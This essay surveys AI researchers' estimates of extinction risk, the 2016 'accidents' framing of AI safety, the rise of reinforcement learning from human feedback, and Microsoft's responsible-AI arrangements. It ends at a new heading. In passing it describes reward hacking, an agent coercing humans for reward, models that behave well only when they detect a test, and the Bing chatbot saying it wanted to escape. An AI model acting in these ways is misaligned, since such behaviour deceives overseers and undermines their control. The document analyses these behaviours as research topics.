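AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times in a project led by Katja Grace. The 2016 survey received responses from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. The 2022 survey received 738 responses, a response rate of 17 percent. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The questions hardly changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds can be compared.

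One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assigned probabilities to outcomes for humanity ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 percent in all three rounds. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. That share fell to 38 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so concern did not rise steadily as AI improved.

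Most of the worried respondents were also hopeful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported that 68 percent of respondents in the 2023 round thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The two views are consistent, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still want the surgeon to take a 5 percent risk of death seriously.

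The respondents also found an intelligence explosion more plausible than the 2009 panel had. AI Impacts asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

Answers varied with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A different group was asked how likely people were to cause the same catastrophe through their inability to control advanced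 AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. This narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so either the mention of control made the danger easier to imagine, or the two groups happened to differ.

The forecast dates were even less stable. Respondents in 2023 estimated a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the gap of about 70 years is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions.

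Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Answers this sensitive to wording can't serve as precise forecasts, but they are much better evidence of whether a view is rare, and even 38 percent is far too high for a fringe view.

AI Impacts published the 2024 round of its survey in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarised the results from 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That may not be an increase, since differences in question wording alone changed the share substantially in 2023. Support for AI safety research has risen more clearly, with 72 percent wanting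 society to give it a higher priority, compared with about half in 2016.

### Who answers a survey about AI

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) didn't reply. One reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but this can't rule out a difference in opinion between those who replied and those who didn't, even if they were alike in every recorded way.

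In the worst case, none of the 85 percent who did not respond in 2023 would have given extinction a 10 percent chance. Using the lowest figure, the worried group would then be 38 percent of the 15 percent who did respond, or about 6 percent of everyone contacted. The concern would be a minority view, held by roughly a thousand published researchers. This assumption is extreme, though, because it requires worry to have almost completely determined who replied.

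A strongly self-selected group gives much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who had come to hear about existential risk from AI at Harvard University put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 percent on average before the event began, roughly three times the researchers' mean. The event took place more than two years after the 2023 survey and its organisers changed the question slightly, so self-selection does not explain all of the difference. Still, if the AI Impacts respondents had been mostly enthusiasts for the subject, their median would probably have been higher than 5 percent.

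Surveys of AI researchers may also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might well choose another career.

### Possible, but rarely the main worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) criticised AI Impacts' surveys for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. They argued that this question treats researchers as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also noted that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

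In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted by hand the 3,718 answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". In the same survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI at least equalled the risks.

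This finding is consistent with the AI Impacts results because the two teams measured different things. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may reasonably worry more about the misinformation she already sees. The UCL team let each respondent name only one main worry, so a concern shared by half the field could still rank near the bottom.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, lists all the worries, and the list also makes the 3 percent less striking. No single worry got more than 11 percent. Alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk, got 4.0 percent, the same as privacy. Bias got 4.5 percent and environmental harm 1.3 percent, and nobody calls privacy or bias a fringe concern. Existential risk, alignment and control, and human disempowerment add up to at most about 8 percent, close to the share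 for misinformation. But malicious use, misuse and careless use, added the same way, come to nearly 25 percent, so the UCL team were right that researchers worry mostly about what people will do with AI.

Their response rate was no better than the one critics objected to in AI Impacts' work. About 8 percent of the people they invited began the survey, and about 4 percent gave usable answers. Anyone who dismisses one result for its low response rate has to dismiss the other.

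Researchers can also agree that a risk deserves attention without having studied it. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 78 percent of experts in a survey by Severin Field agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument for why a machine might resist human control. If most researchers don't know this argument, both their doubts about loss of control and their agreement that catastrophic risks deserve concern are weaker evidence than their expertise suggests.

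### What researchers thought their colleagues thought

An opinion can be common and still seem eccentric, because people judge how common it is from what they hear others say. A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, tried to measure this in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought agreed. It reported the answers of 327 people who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences and journals. They were about 5 percent of everyone who qualified, and Americans and Twitter users were over-represented.

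On AI risk, the respondents were divided:

- 58 percent agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers.
- 57 percent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.
- 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The 36 percent figure is hard to interpret. "Plausible" might mean a 1 percent chance to one person and a serious prospect to another. Some respondents were thinking of an unreliable system that launches weapons by mistake, which wouldn't require AGI. Others complained that nuclear war was too high a bar and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues took these complaints to mean that the figure understated how many people were seriously concerned about AI's harms.

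The respondents guessed their colleagues' views on AGI about right. They knew that the subject was controversial and that opinion was split near the middle, so they did not believe in 2022 that only cranks cared about AGI.

They badly misjudged their colleagues' views on other subjects. Only 17 percent believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was 47 percent. While 82 percent wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring sciences such as linguistics, the average guess was 53 percent.

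Michael and colleagues suggested that such mistakes can affect what people research. A young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it. Her silence then makes the topic look even less popular. Vocal people make their views look more popular, which may be why supporters of scaling seemed so numerous.

A minority opinion can go unnoticed by chance. If 36 percent of researchers think an AI catastrophe is plausible, someone who asks three of them at random has about a one in four chance of finding nobody who agrees. That chance is higher if the three work in the same laboratory and share its opinions, or if the one who agrees prefers not to admit it. An executive who asks a few trusted engineers whether serious people worry about this could honestly conclude that they don't.

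People who were already worried about AI could also underestimate how many researchers agreed with them. When one of the researchers posted the results online in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a reader replied that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or think it could be catastrophic.

### The letter of 2015 and the statement of 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about AI research. Its signatories, who included Horvitz, Selman, Musk, Hassabis and LeCun, agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its potential benefits were huge and that researchers should look for ways to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction. It shows that research on making AI safe was respectable by then, but not how many signatories believed in the danger, since Musk and LeCun both signed despite holding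 opposite views of it.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a much starker statement in May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people were finding it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to make this easier. A public list of names is a sensible remedy because it lets readers see who else is concerned.

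Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three leading frontier labs, all signed. The chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did not. Gates signed, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of the few serving executives of a large technology company to sign, according to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. The following month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, Cook called for regulation but didn't address the question.

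The division between the labs and the larger companies therefore existed within Microsoft, and also within Google, where Hassabis signed but Sundar Pichai didn't. A missing signature is weak evidence of disbelief, because a chief executive with shareholders and lawyers to consider has reasons not to sign a statement that mentions extinction, whatever he thinks privately.

The signatures are also limited evidence of how widely researchers shared the concern. Nobody knows how many people the organisers asked and how many refused, so the number of names is little help in estimating the share who agreed. The 2023 sentence also gives no probability. Someone who thought AI had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction could sign it in good conscience, because a 1 percent chance of losing everyone is worth a global effort. The signatories didn't have to agree on a remedy either, unlike the employees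 behind *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), who asked for specific help from the US government. The names do show that a person could take the danger seriously in public and keep a senior position in the field.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI's dangers full-time, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, according to Alexander. Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award were now warning that the technology might be catastrophic. The prize doesn't make them good forecasters, and LeCun, the third winner, held the opposite view. But by the middle of 2023 the warnings no longer came only from outside AI, as Selman remembered they had in 2009.

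### Researchers' views since 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The 2009 panel had called this process an intelligence explosion and doubted it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. Lab staff may know more about the newest systems, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join a lab, but 25 interviews can't show which explanation is right.

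Some recent figures sound more alarming than they are because the threshold for harm was low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. But the examples of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause. In the May and June 2026 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harmful event by 2050, but 50 deaths were enough to qualify. These answers show that experts expect serious accidents and attacks, but not how many expect people to lose control of AI.

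Opinion about what to do has moved further. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman contrasted their field with biology in 1975, when scientists suspended some of their experiments. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

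## How the framing shaped research agendas

The warning that a superintelligence might kill everyone gives engineers nothing to build or measure. Someone has to restate it as a fault that engineers recognise before researchers can publish papers on it, build benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods) and hire people to improve the scores. Over the past decade, researchers have framed the trouble with AI as one of accidents, fairness or product quality, and each framing has led to different work.

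### From superintelligence to accidents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for years that a machine smarter than people could cause human extinction. Amodei took them seriously early on. Alexander links to a 62-page debate about strategy that Amodei had with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Amodei worked in technology. By 2016 he was a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and he wanted problems he could test on existing systems.

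Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five of them. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They mentioned superintelligent agents in their introduction, but thought that such extreme scenarios encouraged needless speculation and that researchers could discuss accidents without them. Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

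- **Negative side effects.** The robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, so it knocks over a vase that stands in the way. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything in an office that a robot might damage.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Nobody wants to answer a question about every object on the floor, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers.
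- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** A robot that learned to clean on a factory floor may use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check often whether the system is meeting it. Unsafe exploration and mistakes in unfamiliar environments are failures of learning, which can happen even if the objective is correct.

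The older warnings are still recognisable in this list. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects side effects with Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and does so at the expense of everything else. Amodei himself said in an August 2016 podcast (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*) that the same faults in a system more powerful than people would lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios. The 2016 paper's section on reward hacking also notes that an agent whose reward depends on a human may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward".

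The underlying argument survived, but the problem was now attributed to design error and treated as less urgent. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, told readers of Google's research blog that such problems were "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The remedy was now a series of experiments of a kind that machine-learning researchers already knew how to run.

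### What the new description gained

AI safety quickly became a respectable subject. That summer Conn had watched researchers at White House meetings on AI insist that everyone talk only about short-term problems, and Amodei's paper suited them. Amodei recalled headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", and said that even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly opposed talk of long-term risk, thought these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and that they now had a problem on which a researcher could "sit down and write a paper".

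*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied all five problems to programs that improve through a process resembling natural selection. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a benchmark for side effects. In one of the benchmark's simple simulated worlds, an agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. Researchers also developed a method called inverse reward design, in which the agent assumes that its designer left something out of the objective, which prevented some of the damage.

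Hiring was slower. In July 2017 Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, said its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, his co-author on the paper, and that a third person was about to join.

### What it left out

One topic lost from research agendas was existential risk, the danger that had started the discussion. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of discussed it explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons, including its association with science fiction and researchers' habit of explaining their work by its smaller, present-day uses. They thought the overlap between small and large problems was useful, but warned that a technique that works on today's AI and fails on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. For example, success in teaching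 a robot not to break vases tells us little about how to control a system that can deceive the people checking its work.

The description also left out much of what causes accidents now. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared some of the robot's problems with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. One cause sounds like a problem for machine-learning researchers, since the car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber had also put a human operator in the car to catch the mistakes expected of an experimental vehicle, and she was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and American crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

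Two years earlier, a driver had died in a Tesla whose Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. He could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it too much to be ready to take over. In both cases, a safety mechanism existed but people didn't use it.

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a departure from what the designer intended. That definition excludes harm that a company causes knowingly and attacks by criminals using a well-designed system. They listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as urgent related subjects, but left them to others.

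### Fairness, transparency and accountability

In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei said this was one of the incidents that made him interested in safety, and he analysed it as distributional shift. The system had learned largely from pictures of white people, and it should have detected that the new pictures were unlike those. Someone who works on AI ethics, the study of the social harms that AI does now, would be more likely to ask why Google collected those pictures, who tested the product and what the people it mislabelled could do about it. Both analyses can be correct, but the first leads to research on how a model estimates its own uncertainty, and the second to audits, rules about data and legal responsibility.

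Ethics researchers and safety researchers have quarrelled over money and attention for years. Roytburg and Miller describe each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction diverts talent, funding and public attention from people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups. Safety researchers answer that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes in how engineers train models.

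The complaint about diversion assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to ethics, but a philanthropist who worries about extinction might instead have paid for pandemic research. The complaint is more convincing when applied to attention, because a parliamentary hearing has limited time. The safety researchers' reply is a fair criticism of some ethics papers, but the Uber crash is a good counterexample. Telling managers to check whether operators are watching the road is a specific and cheap remedy, even though it doesn't change the model.

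Researchers on the two sides seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. The fields still overlap, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had published work containing both fields' keywords.

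AI safety and AI ethics researchers quarrel loudly in public, but their research contains little sustained argument between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify 3,536 papers and checked a sample of its decisions themselves. In 95 percent of the papers, the authors did not engage seriously with the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers. This lack of engagement needn't mean hostility, since someone writing about the mathematics of neural networks may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination.

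Part of the dispute is about which work may be called "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition of AI safety that includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI. Work on biased hiring tools would then count. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk as though the field were narrower. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) recommends presenting AI safety as part of the ordinary safety of technology, partly because this could bring in more funding and support.

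### Alignment as product quality

The most commercially important piece of safety research, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), described a way to train agents without a hand-written formula for scoring their behaviour. One task was to make a simulated robot do a backflip, which most people can recognise but nobody can easily define in a formula. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent practised until the reward model rated its behaviour highly.

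The calculation resembles the one used for chess ratings. If the reward model gives clip A a total of *a* points and clip B a total of *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal totals give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the points until the predictions fit people's actual choices. The agent learned its backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

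Five years later OpenAI applied the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on a web page rather than to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model rated highly.

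The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The final training run took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

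With that conclusion, alignment became a way to improve a product. The authors still had a safety purpose. They wanted alignment to have a low "tax", meaning a small loss of performance elsewhere, because otherwise developers of more capable systems might not use it. They also acknowledged that improving current models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, Christiano called the method a "basic solution" in 2023, intended to make harder problems easier to work on. By then OpenAI had used the method to build ChatGPT.

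When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there were many theories instead of rejecting the premise. It also usually followed harmful instructions, and when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

A more serious limit is that the reward model learns what people approve of, which may not be what is true. The 2016 paper had described this kind of failure using a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach, because using more bleach usually means cleaning better. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain. Human approval can likewise be a good sign of quality until a system is trained hard to produce it. Bengio and colleagues' example of AI systems that became more convincing but no more accurate fits this pattern. The method therefore works less well where people can't judge the answers,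 which is where the problem of scalable oversight is most serious.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers attacking the other field's approach were nearly four times as likely to discuss reward models as papers that ignore it. Some of these recent critics point to a second limit, doubting that anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into one target. Ouyang and colleagues had conceded that no system could be aligned with everyone's preferences at once. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

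Some safety researchers still hope to repeat the commercial success. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, delivered in December 2025, Gleave argued for safety techniques so effective that companies would gain a competitive advantage by adopting them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise expects "market-like forces" to spread good practices among companies. This can work for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot ignoring their instructions, but they have no way of noticing when a chatbot behaves well only because it has detected a test.

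### Did the framing direct the research?

There is good evidence that describing AI risk as a set of accidents led to particular experiments. In a 2016 safety paper, Amodei, Christiano and colleagues suggested teaching an agent to play Atari games from a small number of reward signals. A year later Christiano, Amodei and other co-authors taught agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of their behavior, without showing the agents the score. They cited Bostrom and the 2016 paper to explain why the work mattered.

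The method was older. Christiano and colleagues listed experiments from 2009 onwards in which machines learned from human feedback, and said that their own work followed the same basic approach as research from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning, which had recently become much more powerful. They also discussed a related technique, inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and cited a 2000 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng. Ng helped to invent that technique without being motivated by worry about evil AI, which he later dismissed as premature.

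Available methods also influenced the framing. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today", so a danger that nobody could yet test had little chance of being included. They acknowledged that other researchers had already studied safe exploration and distributional shift extensively. For these two problems, the paper mostly gave existing research a new name and rationale. It probably had more effect on research into side effects and reward hacking, which few people had studied.

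Product needs are the strongest rival explanation for the spread of human feedback. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is a defence of the early work by one of the people who did it. One commenter thought that without that work, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have developed the method "or something else equally good". That is plausible, since any company selling a chatbot wants it to answer users' questions. But Schulman also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so he is a poor example of someone unfamiliar with the safety agenda.

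In the same post, the author and a reader disagreed about how much the method mattered commercially. The author thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. The reader objected that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT's success had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. OpenAI's InstructGPT tests support the reader on whether feedback improved on imitation. People preferred the fully trained model 73 percent of the time over one that had only imitated examples, though this doesn't show how much better its answers were. If the reader was also right that ChatGPT sped up AI, research that began as a precaution against powerful AI helped to bring it sooner.

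The best evidence that framing matters independently of methods comes from comparing AI ethics research with AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that both fields use autoencoders, networks that compress information into a simpler form. Ethics researchers use them to look for bias in what a model has learned, while safety researchers use them to find the concepts inside it, so the method can't be the reason they ask different questions.

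The framing of AI risk is hard to separate from the institutions that promote it. A student who enters a prize competition on existential risk may be persuaded by the argument, attracted by the prize, or both. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues traced how the safety community spread its ideas through such competitions, as well as career advice, web forums, forecasting and research papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that they also saw a risk of intellectual monoculture in this close-knit group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions outside universities, safety researchers avoided some of academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths.

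Most likely, the framing influenced which questions researchers started with, the available methods determined which of them they could make progress on, and customers' needs determined which results companies developed on a large scale. Research on human feedback had all three in its favour. Research explicitly framed as addressing existential risk had committed believers but few experiments and no customers.

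## Microsoft's changing attention to safety

Microsoft had AI customers long before it trained its own frontier models, so it mostly treated safety as a matter of making products that customers could trust. After 2019, its partner, OpenAI, was largely responsible for working out how to control a superhuman system. Then in November 2025 Microsoft announced a team to build superintelligence itself, and ten months later it published draft rules that forbid its models from resisting shutdown.

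### Gates and Horvitz in 2015

In January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he couldn't understand why some people were not concerned about superintelligent AI. Eric Horvitz, who then led a Microsoft research laboratory, was one of those people. Like his 2009 panel, he doubted that people would lose control of AI.

Gates and Horvitz disagreed less than this suggests. Gates was saying how seriously people should take a danger he expected in a few decades, while Horvitz was predicting that the worst would not happen. Horvitz still thought the subject worth studying and signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter that same month.

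The committees and rules Microsoft created over the next few years fit Horvitz's view better. They dealt with unfair, insecure or deceptive products, which a software firm has to worry about whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Gates no longer ran the company, so his remark didn't commit it to hiring anyone. The committees and rules are only indirect evidence of how Microsoft divided its research budget, but they are better evidence than either man's opinion.

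Gates's own opinion is unclear. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 whether "strong A.I." worried him, he replied, "It's fine, there's no threat" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*). Less than three months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. His March answer may have been about the chatbots of the day, since he went on to complain about people trying to make them look stupid.

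### The responsible AI machinery

Microsoft drafted its first AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. They cover fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Chief executive Satya Nadella set out responsibilities for both machines and people in an early essay for *Slate*, according to a summary by Digital Trends. He cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves.

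An internal committee called Aether studied the difficult cases. Slides from a talk by Horvitz describe two of them. One was Copilot, which writes code for programmers. Aether found that it could introduce security holes, help attackers produce malware at scale, leak information and generate offensive content, and that programmers might rely on it too much. The study led to more than 30 requests, new safety features and closer monitoring. The other was synthetic voice software, which Aether found could enable new kinds of fraud and impersonation. Microsoft put that product through a "sensitive uses" review and set policies to restrict some uses while allowing others.

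According to Technology Record, the Office of Responsible AI has the job of putting the principles into practice inside the company and also works on new laws and standards. The Responsible AI Standard turns the principles into requirements for the people who build products.

These arrangements carried different amounts of authority. In the Copilot case, Aether acted as an adviser, investigating and then asking for changes. A sensitive-uses review could limit what customers did with a product. The Standard gives reviewers the best grounds for delaying a launch, because a team has either met a requirement or it hasn't. Microsoft announced in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it had re-engineered the Standard and strengthened its reviews before release. By the end of 2023, 99 percent of employees had completed a responsible AI module, but a record of the launches that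 reviewers had delayed would be better evidence of their power.

Most of this work concerns AI systems that make mistakes or that people misuse. Reviewers could have treated loss of control as a question of "reliability and safety", but the problems Aether found in Copilot and synthetic voice involved mistakes or misuse. Microsoft also had a practical reason to leave loss of control to others, because OpenAI trained the most capable models that Microsoft sold. Microsoft could test those models, filter their answers and restrict their uses, but it didn't decide how they were trained.

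### The Bing chatbot and the Ethics and Society team

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot said that it wanted to escape the chatbox, that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose admitted that he had pushed it "out of its comfort zone", for instance by asking about its "shadow self". Gates thought it wasn't clear whom to blame when people provoked a chatbot in this way.

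Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice-president for search and AI, wrote that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and produce a tone the company had not intended. Mollman reports that Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day, then allowed six per session a week later.

Limiting the length of conversations was a sensible fix for a search engine, because the model misbehaved in long conversations and few searches need them. But the limit only avoided the problem, without changing the model. It also would not work for an AI agent that customers buy because it can work alone for hours.

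Microsoft also cut its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, and responded to criticism by saying it had expanded its other responsible AI staff. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 to more than 400 members in the second half of that year. That community may include people with other main jobs, though. And if the departing staff had influenced products early in their design, colleagues who review nearly finished ones could not fully replace them, even in larger numbers.

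Responsible AI and alignment are separate kinds of work, so neither the cut nor the growth is good evidence of how seriously Microsoft took the risk of losing control of AI.

### What Nadella said and Microsoft promised in 2023

In June 2023, Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", a remark that makes him sound more dismissive than he was. He explained that the industrial revolution had reached the part of the world where he grew up much later than it reached the West, and that he wanted AI to bring abundance to all eight billion people. He was talking about who would benefit and didn't discuss whether anyone could control the technology.

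Nadella had discussed control in February, when a CBS interviewer, a little embarrassed by her own question, asked about AI going wrong in a way that was "lights out for humanity". Lovely quotes him as replying, "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem". Nadella proposed to prevent this by starting with uses in which people were "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge.

That is a reasonable policy for a company that sells AI, and it can be followed before anyone solves alignment. But the company has to keep turning down uses in which people have less control, even when customers want them. By 2026 Microsoft was selling businesses a platform for long-running agents.

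In July 2023, as part of voluntary commitments arranged by the White House, Microsoft (2023) promised to have independent experts test any highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future" for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. It would also share summaries of the tests with "key stakeholders". The promise went well beyond concerns about biased hiring tools, but it required little of Microsoft at the time because OpenAI supplied its best models. A promise to test a model is also weaker than a promise to withhold it if it does badly.

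Microsoft was less keen on rules that governments could enforce. Lovely cites a November 2023 investigation that found the company had been influential in lobbying to keep models like the one behind ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act. The lobbying failed. Microsoft was resisting these obligations while promising care in Washington, though a company can have honest objections to a particular law. In its submission to the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Microsoft again presented its work as a way to "map, measure, and manage risk".

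### Humanist superintelligence

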